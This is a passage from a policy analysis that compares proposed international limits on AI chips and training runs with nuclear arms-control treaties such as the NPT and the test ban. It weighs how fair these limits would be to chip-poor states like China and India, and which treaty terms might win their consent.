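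These countries also could not avoid a freeze by refusing to sign it. If the chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea shipped only replacement chips, and only to members, non-members could not buy new chips either. A run cap is easier to stay out of, since a country that already has its chips needs nobody's permission to use them. The United States, China and the chipmaking countries could therefore agree on a freeze that determined how much compute Kenya or Bangladesh could have, without either country taking part in the negotiations.

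## Nuclear treaties and the complaint about haves and have-nots

A freeze on chip holdings would give every state an allowance based on what it held on a particular date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 also classifies states by a cutoff date, and critics have long complained that it divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. Opponents of a freeze could make the same complaint. But the nuclear test ban and the proposed ban on making bomb material, which are also relevant to China's position, are closer parallels to the caps than the NPT.

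### The bargain in the NPT

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia took), the United Kingdom, France and China. China qualified with little more than two years to spare. No other state can now qualify. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would now mean giving up its weapons.

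| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not hand over weapons or help others get them | Must not acquire weapons |
| III | No duty to accept inspection | Must accept inspection of all peaceful nuclear material |
| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear energy, duty to help others use it if able | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | The same |

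The treaty doesn't limit how many weapons the five hold, and Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. An amendment needs the approval of all five, so the other members can't add a deadline by majority vote. They once had some leverage, because the treaty originally ran for 25 years and the parties then had to decide whether to extend it. They lost that leverage in May 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

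A freeze would restrict the leader more than the NPT does. It would stop the United States at 72 units of compute, whereas the NPT sets no limit on the warheads of the five nuclear states it recognizes. The ratio cap that American hawks would like best is closer to the NPT in this respect, because it limits China but not the American total. But the NPT promises the have-nots something in return, and a bare freeze has no equivalent of Article IV or Article VI. A freeze would also treat the have-nots unequally, since Brazil could keep more chips than Bangladesh for as long as the treaty lasted, while the NPT allows neither country any nuclear weapons.

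### India's complaint

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in the Foreign Affairs article *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five established nuclear powers safer. He said India would accept either disarmament or equal security for everyone, but not one standard for states with nuclear deterrents and another for states without them. A Chinese official could make almost the same argument about chips, and Washington would then have to explain why 10 units are enough for China if 72 make the United States safer and richer.

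Singh thought the 1995 extension had made the inequality much worse. Governments could regard the five arsenals as temporary while the treaty had a fixed term, but in his view the extension made them legitimate for ever. A freeze with an expiry date would be less open to this objection.

Singh also pointed out that many have-nots are protected by another country's nuclear weapons. The American deterrent covers Japan, South Korea and Australia, while Africa and southern Asia have nothing similar. The equivalent for chips would be dependable access to another country's AI. A country whose companies can always rent American compute has less reason to resent a freeze than one whose supply the US government might cut off. Canada's prime minister already doubts how dependable that access is.

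Singh was defending something India had already done, and Indian governments had motives besides fairness. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998) attributes part of India's tougher line in 1996 to that year's election, which produced a weak coalition that gained support by opposing an unpopular treaty. But India was already making the complaint before the election. In October 1995, Foreign Minister Pranab Mukherjee told the UN General Assembly that the haves were supposed to stop refining and enlarging their arsenals, and that this balance "was never honoured" (quoted in Ghose, *Negotiating the CTBT*).

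### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a closing document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes much of the impasse to a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international safeguards. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft forward because he saw no consensus. He called the third failure "disastrous for this regime".

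The five nuclear powers had already weakened the draft's language on disarmament. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), they forced out wording that called on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently, and removed milder requests for openness about their arsenals. The last limits on American and Russian nuclear forces had expired less than four months earlier.

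*A Broken Bargain* (2026), an essay from the British nuclear policy think tank BASIC, argues that all three failures happened because the five have come to treat disarmament and non-proliferation as separate duties, and so press Iran and others for restraint while modernising their own weapons. The essay calls such pressure legitimate but objects that "demands for restraint travel only in one direction".

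An American negotiator who offered China or India a freeze now and a smaller gap later would face governments that have had 58 years to see how a promise to negotiate in good faith works without a deadline. They would probably want the treaty itself to state how far the gap must narrow and by when.

### Why almost every state has joined

Nearly every government has nevertheless accepted the bargain. The NPT has 190 members, and none has left since North Korea in 2003 (Wan 2026, *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Chatham House also considers the record impressive by historical standards, since far fewer states have the bomb than analysts in the 1960s feared. Wan is gloomier and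 warns that the treaty could gradually become irrelevant even if no state leaves it.

Nobody can know how many states would have built the bomb without the NPT, and American security guarantees probably dissuaded some of them. But the NPT's membership shows that governments can resent an unequal treaty and still prefer it to none. A state that gives up the bomb benefits if its neighbours give it up too.

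Most NPT members gave up a weapon they had never planned to build, but almost every government wants more compute, and few fear a neighbour's data centre. Fewer states would therefore probably volunteer for a freeze on chips than joined the NPT.

### Test limits and run caps

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited each nuclear test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Like a cap on the size of training runs, the treaty did not limit the number of tests. Both countries kept the larger weapons they already had. A companion treaty in 1976 allowed several 150-kiloton explosions as part of a single test, and a company training one model in several stages might ask for a similar compromise. According to Mistry, the US Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990.

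The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further and banned all test explosions by all parties, with no cut-off date and no privileged group of states. India had been the first country to call for an end to testing, in 1954, and welcomed the negotiations when they began in 1994. Two years later it told the General Assembly that it would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later".

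India argued that the same rule affects states differently when some have already finished what it forbids. In August 1996 its negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the nuclear powers could keep improving their weapons without explosions by using computer simulation, lasers and sub-critical tests, which compress nuclear material without setting off a chain reaction. India had asked for a ban on these methods too, according to the United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996). The nuclear powers could check their simulations against hundreds of past tests, whereas India had conducted only one.

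A run cap would have the same weakness, because it would leave the American advantage in smaller experiments untouched. China could respond as India did, by asking for limits on those experiments too. Barnett's cap on the total FLOP each actor may use in a month would limit them, but inspectors would then have to track everything the chips do, not just the largest runs.

The leaders would also keep the models they had already trained. Suppose an American company finishes a run of 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest in the worked example, just before a cap takes effect, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Under a cap of 3 × 10²⁷, a Chinese company could legally match that model after about a year. Under a cap of 10²⁴, which is 9,000 times less compute than the old model used, matching it would take a little over eight years. If the treaty also restricted research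 into better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, the wait would be longer. The low cap therefore makes new models equal almost everywhere but preserves the lead of whoever trained the last big one, so chip-poor states would have good reason to ask what happens to that model.

India's second objection was that the test ban did not commit its parties to eliminating nuclear weapons within a fixed period. Prakash Shah, India's ambassador, said India had not even asked them to name the date. He argued that without such a commitment, the treaty would only stop weapons from spreading to new countries (the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996)).

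The dispute over entry into force made India angrier. After India announced that it would not sign, the negotiators added a clause under which the treaty would take effect only once 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. Shah called this "implied coercion". In practice the clause gave every one of those states a veto, and the ban has never entered into force. A treaty capping training runs could avoid this problem by taking effect once the few states with enough chips to break a cap of 3 × 10²⁷ had joined.

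Pakistan shared most of India's criticisms of the text. It too wanted a wider ban and clearer commitments to disarm. But its ambassador, Munir Akram, said in Geneva that Pakistan was prepared to endorse the draft as a first step, because it would make new types of weapon harder to develop. Most non-aligned countries eventually signed for similar reasons. By July 1998 only India, Pakistan and North Korea among the 44 had not signed, so Pakistan had given up nothing by endorsing the draft. The endorsement was easy to give while a rival was certain to refuse, and the same would be true of a Chinese endorsement of an equal ceiling.

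India's position softened after its own tests in May 1998. Within months, its prime minister was offering to bring talks on joining the treaty to a "successful conclusion", and Singh wrote that India already met the treaty's basic obligation. This suggests that India had objected less to a ban on testing than to a ban that came before it had tested enough. China and France had also kept testing during the negotiations. Likewise, a government that expected a cap on training runs would want its companies to finish a very large model first, and six months' notice would leave time for two 90-day runs.

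### Whether existing stocks count

Fissile material is the enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear bomb explode. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban its production for weapons, and the Conference on Disarmament asked a Canadian diplomat, Gerald Shannon, to find terms on which its members could start talks. Shannon reported in March 1995 that the members had agreed to negotiate a ban that was non-discriminatory, multilateral and verifiable. They had not agreed on whether it should cover existing stocks, so Shannon's mandate left the scope open and allowed any delegation to raise the issue once talks had begun.

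The compromise did not produce a treaty. The conference decides by consensus, so any member can hold it up, and Pakistan has done so since 2009. Pakistan wants a treaty that also deals with existing material. It argues that a ban on new production alone would lock in India's larger stock, including plutonium from power reactors that inspectors don't monitor. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and India want to ban only future production. The first four had all stopped making material for weapons by the mid-1990s, so such a ban would restrict them very little. China has never formally declared that it has stopped.

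At a press conference in September 1996, Ghose said the nuclear powers had stopped producing because there was "already too much material floating around" (the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996)).

India and Pakistan seem to have switched positions between the two disputes. India refused the test ban while Pakistan said it could accept it, and Pakistan blocks the production ban while India says it is ready to negotiate. Each objected to the treaty that would have kept it behind a rival. China might likewise take both sides on chips. It would complain about existing stocks when it faced the United States, but it might defend them if India asked it to cut its own to India's level.

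If a freeze on chips is like a production ban that spares existing stocks, an equal ceiling would fully meet Pakistan's objection to such a ban. A 50% cut for all would meet it only partly, because it would cover existing stocks but leave the ratio between states unchanged.

| Nuclear agreement | What it limits | What the leaders keep | Nearest cap on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Possession by states that had not tested by 1967 | Their weapons, in any number | Ratio cap on China |
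| Threshold treaty of 1974 | Size of each test | Weapons, and any number of smaller tests | High run cap |
| Comprehensive test ban | All test explosions | Weapons, test data and simulation | Low run cap |
| Production ban without stocks | New bomb material | All existing material | Freeze |
| Production ban with stocks | New and existing material | Depends on the cuts | Equal ceiling or 50% cut |
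| Chemical Weapons Convention | All possession | Nothing | Equal ceiling, if set at zero |

But a freeze on chips would be less one-sided than the comparison with fissile material suggests. The nuclear powers had enough material and had already stopped making it, so a freeze would have taken away nothing they still wanted. American companies are still buying chips as fast as they can, and in the 2028 example the United States would give up almost 50 H100e for every one that China gave up. China could still fairly say that a freeze preserved its inferiority.

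### Chips compared with uranium

Writers who want nuclear-style controls on AI often compare AI chips with uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that chips now have the strategic importance that uranium had in the nuclear age. Belfield compares training an AI model with enriching uranium, because each depends on an input that is hard to make and can be tracked. The comparison works best for the supply chain, which is even more concentrated for chips than for nuclear equipment.

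The nuclear comparison is much weaker on how long the input lasts. The plutonium in a warhead has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a state that stopped producing it today would still have nearly all of it centuries from now. AI chips wear out within a few years, so an American lead frozen by treaty would disappear with them unless the treaty allowed replacements.

The replacement clause might therefore matter as much to chip-poor states as the 1995 extension mattered to India. A freeze that barred replacing chips would force the parties to renegotiate within about three years, and chip-poor states would then have something to bargain with. A freeze that allowed replacements would need an expiry date to have the same effect.

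Belfield also argues that a country can't stockpile a few years' supply of chips and then ignore the rules, because new chips improve so quickly that its hoard would soon be out of date. That is true when everyone else keeps buying. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, a country that stops buying when it holds 1% will hold about 0.09% two years later. Under a freeze, nobody else moves ahead, so old chips keep their relative value until they break. So a chip-poor state would fall much further behind if a supplier cut it off than if everyone stopped together.

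Inspectors can also tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while bombs usually need about 90%. The NPT's promise of peaceful technology depends on this difference, since it lets a country have a large nuclear power industry and no bomb. Chips allow no such test, because a chip used to analyze X-rays is physically the same as one used to train a frontier model. A holdings cap would restrict both uses, which is roughly like limiting how many power stations a country may have in order to stop it from building a bomb. A run cap is closer to the NPT on this point because it forbids one use and leaves the rest free.

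Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI chips to become "the currency of economic power", with AI agents doing the work of a skilled labour force. If they are right, a state that accepted a low allowance of chips would be limiting its whole economy, which the NPT never required of any state.

Governments own nuclear weapons and can decide to dismantle them, but companies own most AI chips. If the American government promised to give up the country's chips, it would have to take them from Google and Microsoft or pay the companies for them. Companies also resist inspection. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Cloud companies would have similar fears about inspectors in their data centres.

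The small number of chip factories strengthens the complaint about unfairness. India stayed out of the NPT and built a bomb with its own scientists and plutonium. A country that refused to join a freeze could not do the same with chips if the manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea supplied only members. This would make a freeze easier to enforce than the NPT. But India objected in 1996 to a treaty that seemed to impose obligations without its consent, and that objection would be much harder to answer in the case of a freeze.

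### Belfield's answer to the fairness charge

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only certified countries could import advanced chips. He explicitly intends it as an NPT for AI. It borrows the rule in Article III of the NPT that members may export nuclear material only to states where the material will be under inspection. An International AI Agency would set the standards for certification.

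Belfield would introduce the chip controls in stages. Governments would begin with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number, and reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. They would then record who is responsible for each chip as it changes hands, and audit sellers and data centres at random. Later, manufacturers would have to build security features into the chips, such as location verification. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the final stage.

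Belfield concedes that critics may accuse the agreement, like the NPT, of setting up an "unfair divide", and expects that large chip importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent it. He replies that American export controls already divide the world and will continue for the foreseeable future. Unlike those controls, the agreement would let any excluded state import chips once it met the standards. He also stresses that the agreement would cover very few chips, since the most advanced AI chips are less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

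His best answer to the complaint is that the agreement offers excluded states a way in. A country can still set up a regulator for its AI developers, but it can't change whether it had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967, the NPT's cutoff for nuclear-weapon states. In this respect the agreement is fairer than the NPT or a freeze, which both depend on where states stood on a single day.

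The comparison with export controls is weaker, because a rule can improve on the present system and still be unfair. The comparison also depends on US policy, and the US has both loosened and tightened its chip rules since Belfield wrote in 2024. A country that expected the controls to loosen again would have less reason to accept permanent ones. The share of all chips is also a poor measure of what members would withhold, because most chips go into products like cars and phones, while training a large model requires the few that the agreement covers.

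China would have the most difficulty gaining access this way. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies and leave China out, partly because of Chinese objections to export controls and partly because of fears about espionage. China would then have to satisfy inspectors from a body that excluded it and was led by its main rival. The paper also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs. If governments adopted both plans, China would see the same group of countries licensing everyone else's chips and building the most powerful models.

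Slow rulemaking is another difficulty. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model inspection rules. That is longer than two generations of AI chips last, so every chip in the first registry of a similar AI agency might wear out before the agency finished its rules.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep AI chips away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They argue that every nation shares this interest. Most chip-poor countries would not count as rogue actors, so they would have less to complain about, although someone would still have to decide which states are pariahs.

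Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the great powers rely on deterrence instead of a cap. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. Such threats would make any cap harder to negotiate, because a state that tells inspectors where its chips are may also reveal targets to its rivals. Two nuclear-armed states attacked Iran's safeguarded nuclear sites, though Iran was also in breach of its inspection agreement. A government worried about this would find a freeze riskier than a high run cap, because it would have to list all its chips rather than reveal only its few largest sites.

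## Treaty terms that could change the rankings

A plain freeze does badly in most of the rankings because it limits chip-poor states to the chips they have and gives them nothing in return. Negotiators could make it, or any other cap, more attractive by adding an expiry date, a timetable for narrowing the gap, or chips for states that accept inspection. Most of these terms are promises that the United States would have to keep later, after the cap had given it what it wanted. A chip-poor government would therefore want to know what it could do if the United States broke those promises.

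Researchers who draft such agreements focus mostly on controlling what people do with chips, and less on how many each country has. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals and finds limits on chip production in only two.

### The 2025 draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners keep their chips, so the United States would still have 72 units of compute and China 10. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors could monitor them, but owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into monitored buildings. Everyone could keep using existing models.

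The draft partly settles what happens to very large models that American companies finish before a cap begins. The companies could keep running them but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of training, which is about 0.001% of the original run for a model that took 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The Americans would keep their lead but could do little to extend it. Chip-poor states could also keep using the large models that developers had already released for anyone to download.

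Members would gain easier access to chips, because sales between members would have a presumption of approval and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. This could matter a lot to China, which can't buy the best American chips today. But the presumption of approval wouldn't require members to sell, and the United States could try to keep its own export controls.

Other articles would make it harder for China to catch up by itself. Members would have to restrict research into faster AI chips and better ways of making them. Nvidia and Huawei would face the same rule, but Huawei's newest chip is only half as fast as an H100. Washington and Beijing would both have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, so the United States could keep blocking the machines that Chinese factories lack. The two governments could also limit the world's yearly chip production to replacements and "modest expansion",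 in which case the draft would combine a low cap on training runs with a near-freeze on chip holdings.

In return, China would get a political position it would not have under any of the five options in the ranking tables. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. A Chinese government that cares about status might value an equal vote more than a few extra units of compute.

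Other countries would have much less say than the United States and China. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Fewer than 300 H100e could finish such a run in a day, so an Indian university might need permission from both Washington and Beijing for a one-day training run. The council could amend the treaty without the other members' consent. India would probably object more than any other state, given its complaints about nuclear treaties. Nvidia and the American developers would object too, because they could no longer design better chips or train new frontier models.

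The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. As written, this clause would burden the United States the most, but the other members could probably enforce it only against a small state, not against a country with 72 units and nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees that they left out of the text, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. Such a switch would give China some protection that doesn't depend on American goodwill.

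### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) goes further than any other published plan in making catch-up a goal. It presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describe the deal as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems would rapidly build better AI systems.

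Publishing research would quickly narrow the knowledge gap, and nobody could take back what was already public. A leading state could still stop publishing new results once it had what it wanted from the deal.

Publication would not redistribute any chips, however. At the end of 2025, five leading AI developers were using about 6.1 million H100e, an average of three of today's units each. Two dozen companies of that size would need 73 units, slightly more than the United States has. China's 10 units would support three such companies, and the 18 units in the rest of the world would support six. For dozens of companies to catch up, the world's stock would have to grow faster than the leaders' needs, or the United States would have to share its chips.

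The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power. This is meant to deter cheating and would give China a way to punish a broken promise. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises the idea of putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia for this purpose. He argues that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign countries. He also warns that exposed data centres could tempt a government to seize them, or to strike first during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is steadier because some weapons would survive an attack.

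Unequal holdings also make fair terms difficult. If each side put 10 units within the other's reach, China would expose its entire stock and the United States only a seventh of its own. Even that seventh would need about 6 gigawatts of electricity in Mongolia, more than the whole planned campus in Abu Dhabi. Exposing the same fraction of each stock would be fairer, but the United States would have to place far more chips abroad.

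American officials who want to stay ahead of China would object to the whole plan. Some companies would too, since publishing everything would reveal the leading developers' trade secrets. Anthropic wants the United States to keep its lead, so it would probably object to helping Chinese companies reach the frontier.

### A limit on the share of compute used for research

Larsen and Dean, who both worked on Plan A, have also proposed a limit that companies could adopt much sooner. Their paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), proposes capping the share of its compute that an AI company spends on making models more capable. Companies would regularly publish how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The cap covers experiments, data generation and training, so it would slow the work itself, whereas Amodei's proposed waits between models would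 delay it.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A.

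Unlike a run cap, this proposal would limit the smaller experiments where the American advantage is largest. If a 15% cap applied to each country's whole stock, which is a simplification, the United States would have 10.8 units for capabilities research and China 1.5, so the ratio would stay at 7.2 to one. The American lead in research compute would shrink in absolute terms, as it would under a 50% cut for all. A company could also raise its limit by buying more chips for its customers, since doubling its total would double its research allowance.

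A treaty could narrow the ratio by giving chip-poor states a higher percentage. If China could use 64% of its compute for capabilities research while the United States kept to 15%, the ratio would fall to 1.7 to one without either country giving up any chips. China hawks in Congress would strongly oppose these terms. The administration might tolerate equal percentages more easily than a freeze, because data-centre construction could continue.

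Chip-poor states would benefit without relying on a promise. The company in the example would have 2.7 times as much compute for customers, and it would want to sell that capacity. Prices would probably fall, which would help any country that rents AI, as long as the US government let the companies sell to it. The companies most likely to object are those that lead through research but have too few customers to use the freed chips.

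### Pressure on China

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that puts it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Washington could make this threat by, for example, preparing tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

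China's refusal to join nuclear talks while it is far behind supports the premise. The conclusion is less certain, because a threat makes having no agreement worse for China without making second place better.

In the inferred rankings, China already prefers a high run cap to no agreement, whether its chip production succeeds or fails. Washington would not need a threat to make the run cap attractive, though it might use one to stop Beijing from holding out for better terms. If Chinese production succeeds, however, China ranks a freeze just below no agreement, and a credible threat could reverse that order. Pressure would therefore do most to win Chinese consent to a freeze, the kind of deal that Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse.

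A deal reached through American pressure would last only as long as the threat behind it. China would have a strong reason to reduce its dependence on American technology, as it has done with chips since the export controls began. It could also retaliate, which already worries Washington. And the pressure would not assure China that the United States would keep its side of the deal.

### Monitoring mainly the United States

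A chip-rich state could also offer to accept closer inspection than other states. Suppose the United States had 80 units of compute, China 7 and everyone else 13, and they agreed to a run cap of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Most of the sites that could break the cap would be American, so most of the inspectors would work in the United States. China would have to combine about a third of its chips for 90 days to break the cap. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, it would need only a ninth, so light monitoring of China would be riskier for the United States than under the higher cap.

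Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that concentrating compute in fewer countries makes monitoring easier, because fewer governments have to take part. But they add that a United States with a secure lead might not need an international agreement at all. If export controls and strong security kept other countries from catching up or stealing its models, it could regulate its own companies instead, at least for a while. A more one-sided distribution of chips would therefore make an agreement easier to monitor but give Washington less reason to accept it.

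Washington might accept this version anyway, to persuade China neither to race nor to threaten American data centres. China would probably rank it above an ordinary run cap, because China would learn a lot about American AI and would not have to declare its smuggled chips. American security agencies would rank it near the bottom for the same reasons.

The United States could expel the inspectors at any time. China would know at once that something had changed, but with 7 units to the United States' 80, it could do little to catch up.

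### A timetable for narrowing the gap

A run cap could come with a promise that holdings will converge later, but the gap could grow a great deal before then. If both countries' stocks kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the United States would have 784 units after two years and China 109. To reach two to one, the United States would have to give up 566 units or China would have to add 283, more than all the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

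A more realistic treaty would start immediately and hold the United States at 72 units while China's holdings grew. The ratio of US to Chinese holdings would have to fall by about 23% a year to reach two to one in five years.

| Year | US-to-China ratio | Chinese limit (units) | Chips China would have to add that year (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.2 | 10 | |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 1.2 million |
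| 2 | 4.3 | 16.7 | 1.5 million |
| 3 | 3.3 | 21.6 | 2.0 million |
| 4 | 2.6 | 27.9 | 2.5 million |
| 5 | 2.0 | 36 | 3.3 million |

These additions don't include replacements for worn-out chips. If chips last four years, the 1.5 million H100e that Chinese firms would make in 2028 without foreign memory could sustain a stock of only about 6 million, or 15 units. The ratio would then never fall below 4.8. China could reach two to one only by importing chips or by greatly expanding its own memory production.

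The United States could therefore defeat the timetable without breaking it, by refusing to sell China the chips or equipment needed to use its allowance. IFP, an American think tank, already recommends barring all exports to China of the immersion lithography machines needed to make advanced AI chips, and enforcing the controls on high-bandwidth memory more strictly.

A binding promise to sell chips would need careful wording. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) estimates that the January 2026 export rule would allow China about 850,000 H200s. That limit will hardly grow, because it depends on American purchases of the H200 and American buyers have moved on to better chips. A convergence clause tied to particular chip models could stall in the same way, so China would want one measured in H100-equivalents (H100e).

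China would also want a way to respond if the sales stopped. The treaty could suspend the cap on training runs whenever the United States missed a scheduled sale. That would put pressure on an American government that feared dangerous AI, but one that mainly wanted to win the AI race might welcome the suspension. China would be safer if it received several years' worth of chips before the cap took effect.

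If the timetable were believable, China would probably rank the cap on training runs close to an equal ceiling on chip holdings. American hawks would rank the cap almost as low as the ceiling, because Moolenaar wants an American advantage of at least ten to one and this treaty would end at two to one. The promise to sell chips would have to survive several American elections, since any new Congress or president could stop the sales.

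### A freeze that ends

An expiry date is easier to believe than a timetable because the limits would end without the United States having to do anything. The date would also address part of Singh's complaint about the permanent extension of the NPT.

But an early expiry could hurt China. Suppose the freeze ended at the start of 2028 and chipmakers could immediately produce as much as Epoch AI expects them to without a treaty. In one year, the United States would add about 175 units and China fewer than 4, raising the ratio of American to Chinese holdings from 7.2 to about 18. If the freeze instead ended in 2030 and Huawei reached the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range, China would add about 37 units in the following year. Even if the United States added 175 units that year, the ratio would fall to about 5.

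Both calculations assume that the freeze would not damage the chip industry, but it probably would. Huawei and the Chinese memory makers would have few customers during the freeze and might not build the factories they need. China would want the right to keep expanding its factories, or government money to keep them going.

The expiry date would also force the parties to negotiate again, which would favor whichever side could build faster without a treaty. If China could build faster, it could demand a lower ratio in return for an extension. Otherwise, it might have to make concessions just to keep the ratio at seven to one. A chip-poor state should therefore ask for a treaty that sets the terms of any extension in advance, such as a ratio of five to one.

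An expiry date would probably lead China to rank the freeze higher if Beijing was confident about its chip industry, since the freeze would no longer stop China from catching up in the 2030s. It would do less for the UAE and India, which would still have to put off the data centres they are planning now. Countries with almost no chips would still have almost none when the freeze ended.

### Chips or model access in return for inspection

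The United States has already tried trading access to chips for information about where they go. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, which gave close allies nearly free access and set strict caps for a middle group. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that this group ranged from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia. Data-centre companies could get exemptions if they tracked their advanced chips worldwide and reported on them regularly. The Trump administration dropped the rule about four months later, so companies and countries that had planned around it could not rely on its terms.

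If the United States gave the poorest countries one of its 72 units, or 400,000 H100e, its ratio to China would barely change, but the transfer would be at least ten times what all low-income countries together are likely to have. At the price implied by the Supermicro case, the chips would cost about $7 billion, and they would need roughly 600 megawatts of power. Many countries with almost no chips would probably rank a freeze higher if it came with such an offer and with help to pay for electricity.

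The offer would do much less for states with big plans. India has announced data centres that would hold about 8 units, and the UAE has plans of the same size. The United States would have to give up more than a fifth of its stock to replace what these two countries would lose under a freeze.

China would want chips too, and Washington would gain more from inspections there than anywhere else. The Trump administration could have traded access to the H200 for a count of China's chips, but it opened the Chinese market without getting one.

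Delivered chips are a more reliable benefit than access to models. A country can use chips on its soil for several years even if relations with the supplier go bad, whereas a supplier can cut off a model in a day. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 reminded foreign customers of that risk. But model access is much cheaper to provide and may be all a health ministry needs.

Either benefit may come with political conditions. In *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a leaked State Department letter warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. A treaty could reduce this risk by having an international body hold the chips and release them to each country as it passed its inspections. The supplier would lose control of the chips when it signed, but would regain some influence after about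 four years, when the recipients needed replacements.

### Separate limits for small holders

A freeze could also exempt small holders, for example by letting every state have up to 40,000 H100e (a tenth of a unit), whatever it held when the treaty began. If 150 states used the whole allowance, they would have 15 units between them, so the exemption would add at most 15% to the world total, an increase the United States could accept.

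The exemption would be compatible with a high cap on training runs but not a low one. All 40,000 chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, far below a cap of 3 × 10²⁷ but more than a hundred times the limit of 10²⁴. About 25 states would have to pool their allowances to reach the higher cap in that time. The treaty would need a rule against pooling, and another to stop American or Chinese companies from using small states' allowances for their own chips.

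Since 40,000 H100e would hardly matter to India, negotiators might base the allowance on population instead. At China's present rate of one H100e for about every 350 people, India could hold about 10 units, which is as many as China and more than India has announced. All countries outside the United States and China could together hold about 46 units, up from 18. The UAE's allowance would be only around 30,000 H100e, less than a quarter of what the first stage of its campus would hold. It would need to keep its existing stock and would still oppose the freeze.

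A treaty could exempt weaker chips instead of smaller states. The 2025 American rule did this by leaving chips such as Nvidia's H20 out of the country caps. Poor countries could then buy older chips for hospitals and schools, but China could buy them too, and enough weak chips can still train a large model.

An exemption is a credible promise in one respect, because the United States would give up nothing by keeping it. But permission to own chips is of little use to a country that can't buy them. If the factories in Taiwan and South Korea made only replacement chips, a small state couldn't use its allowance unless the treaty also reserved some new chips for it.
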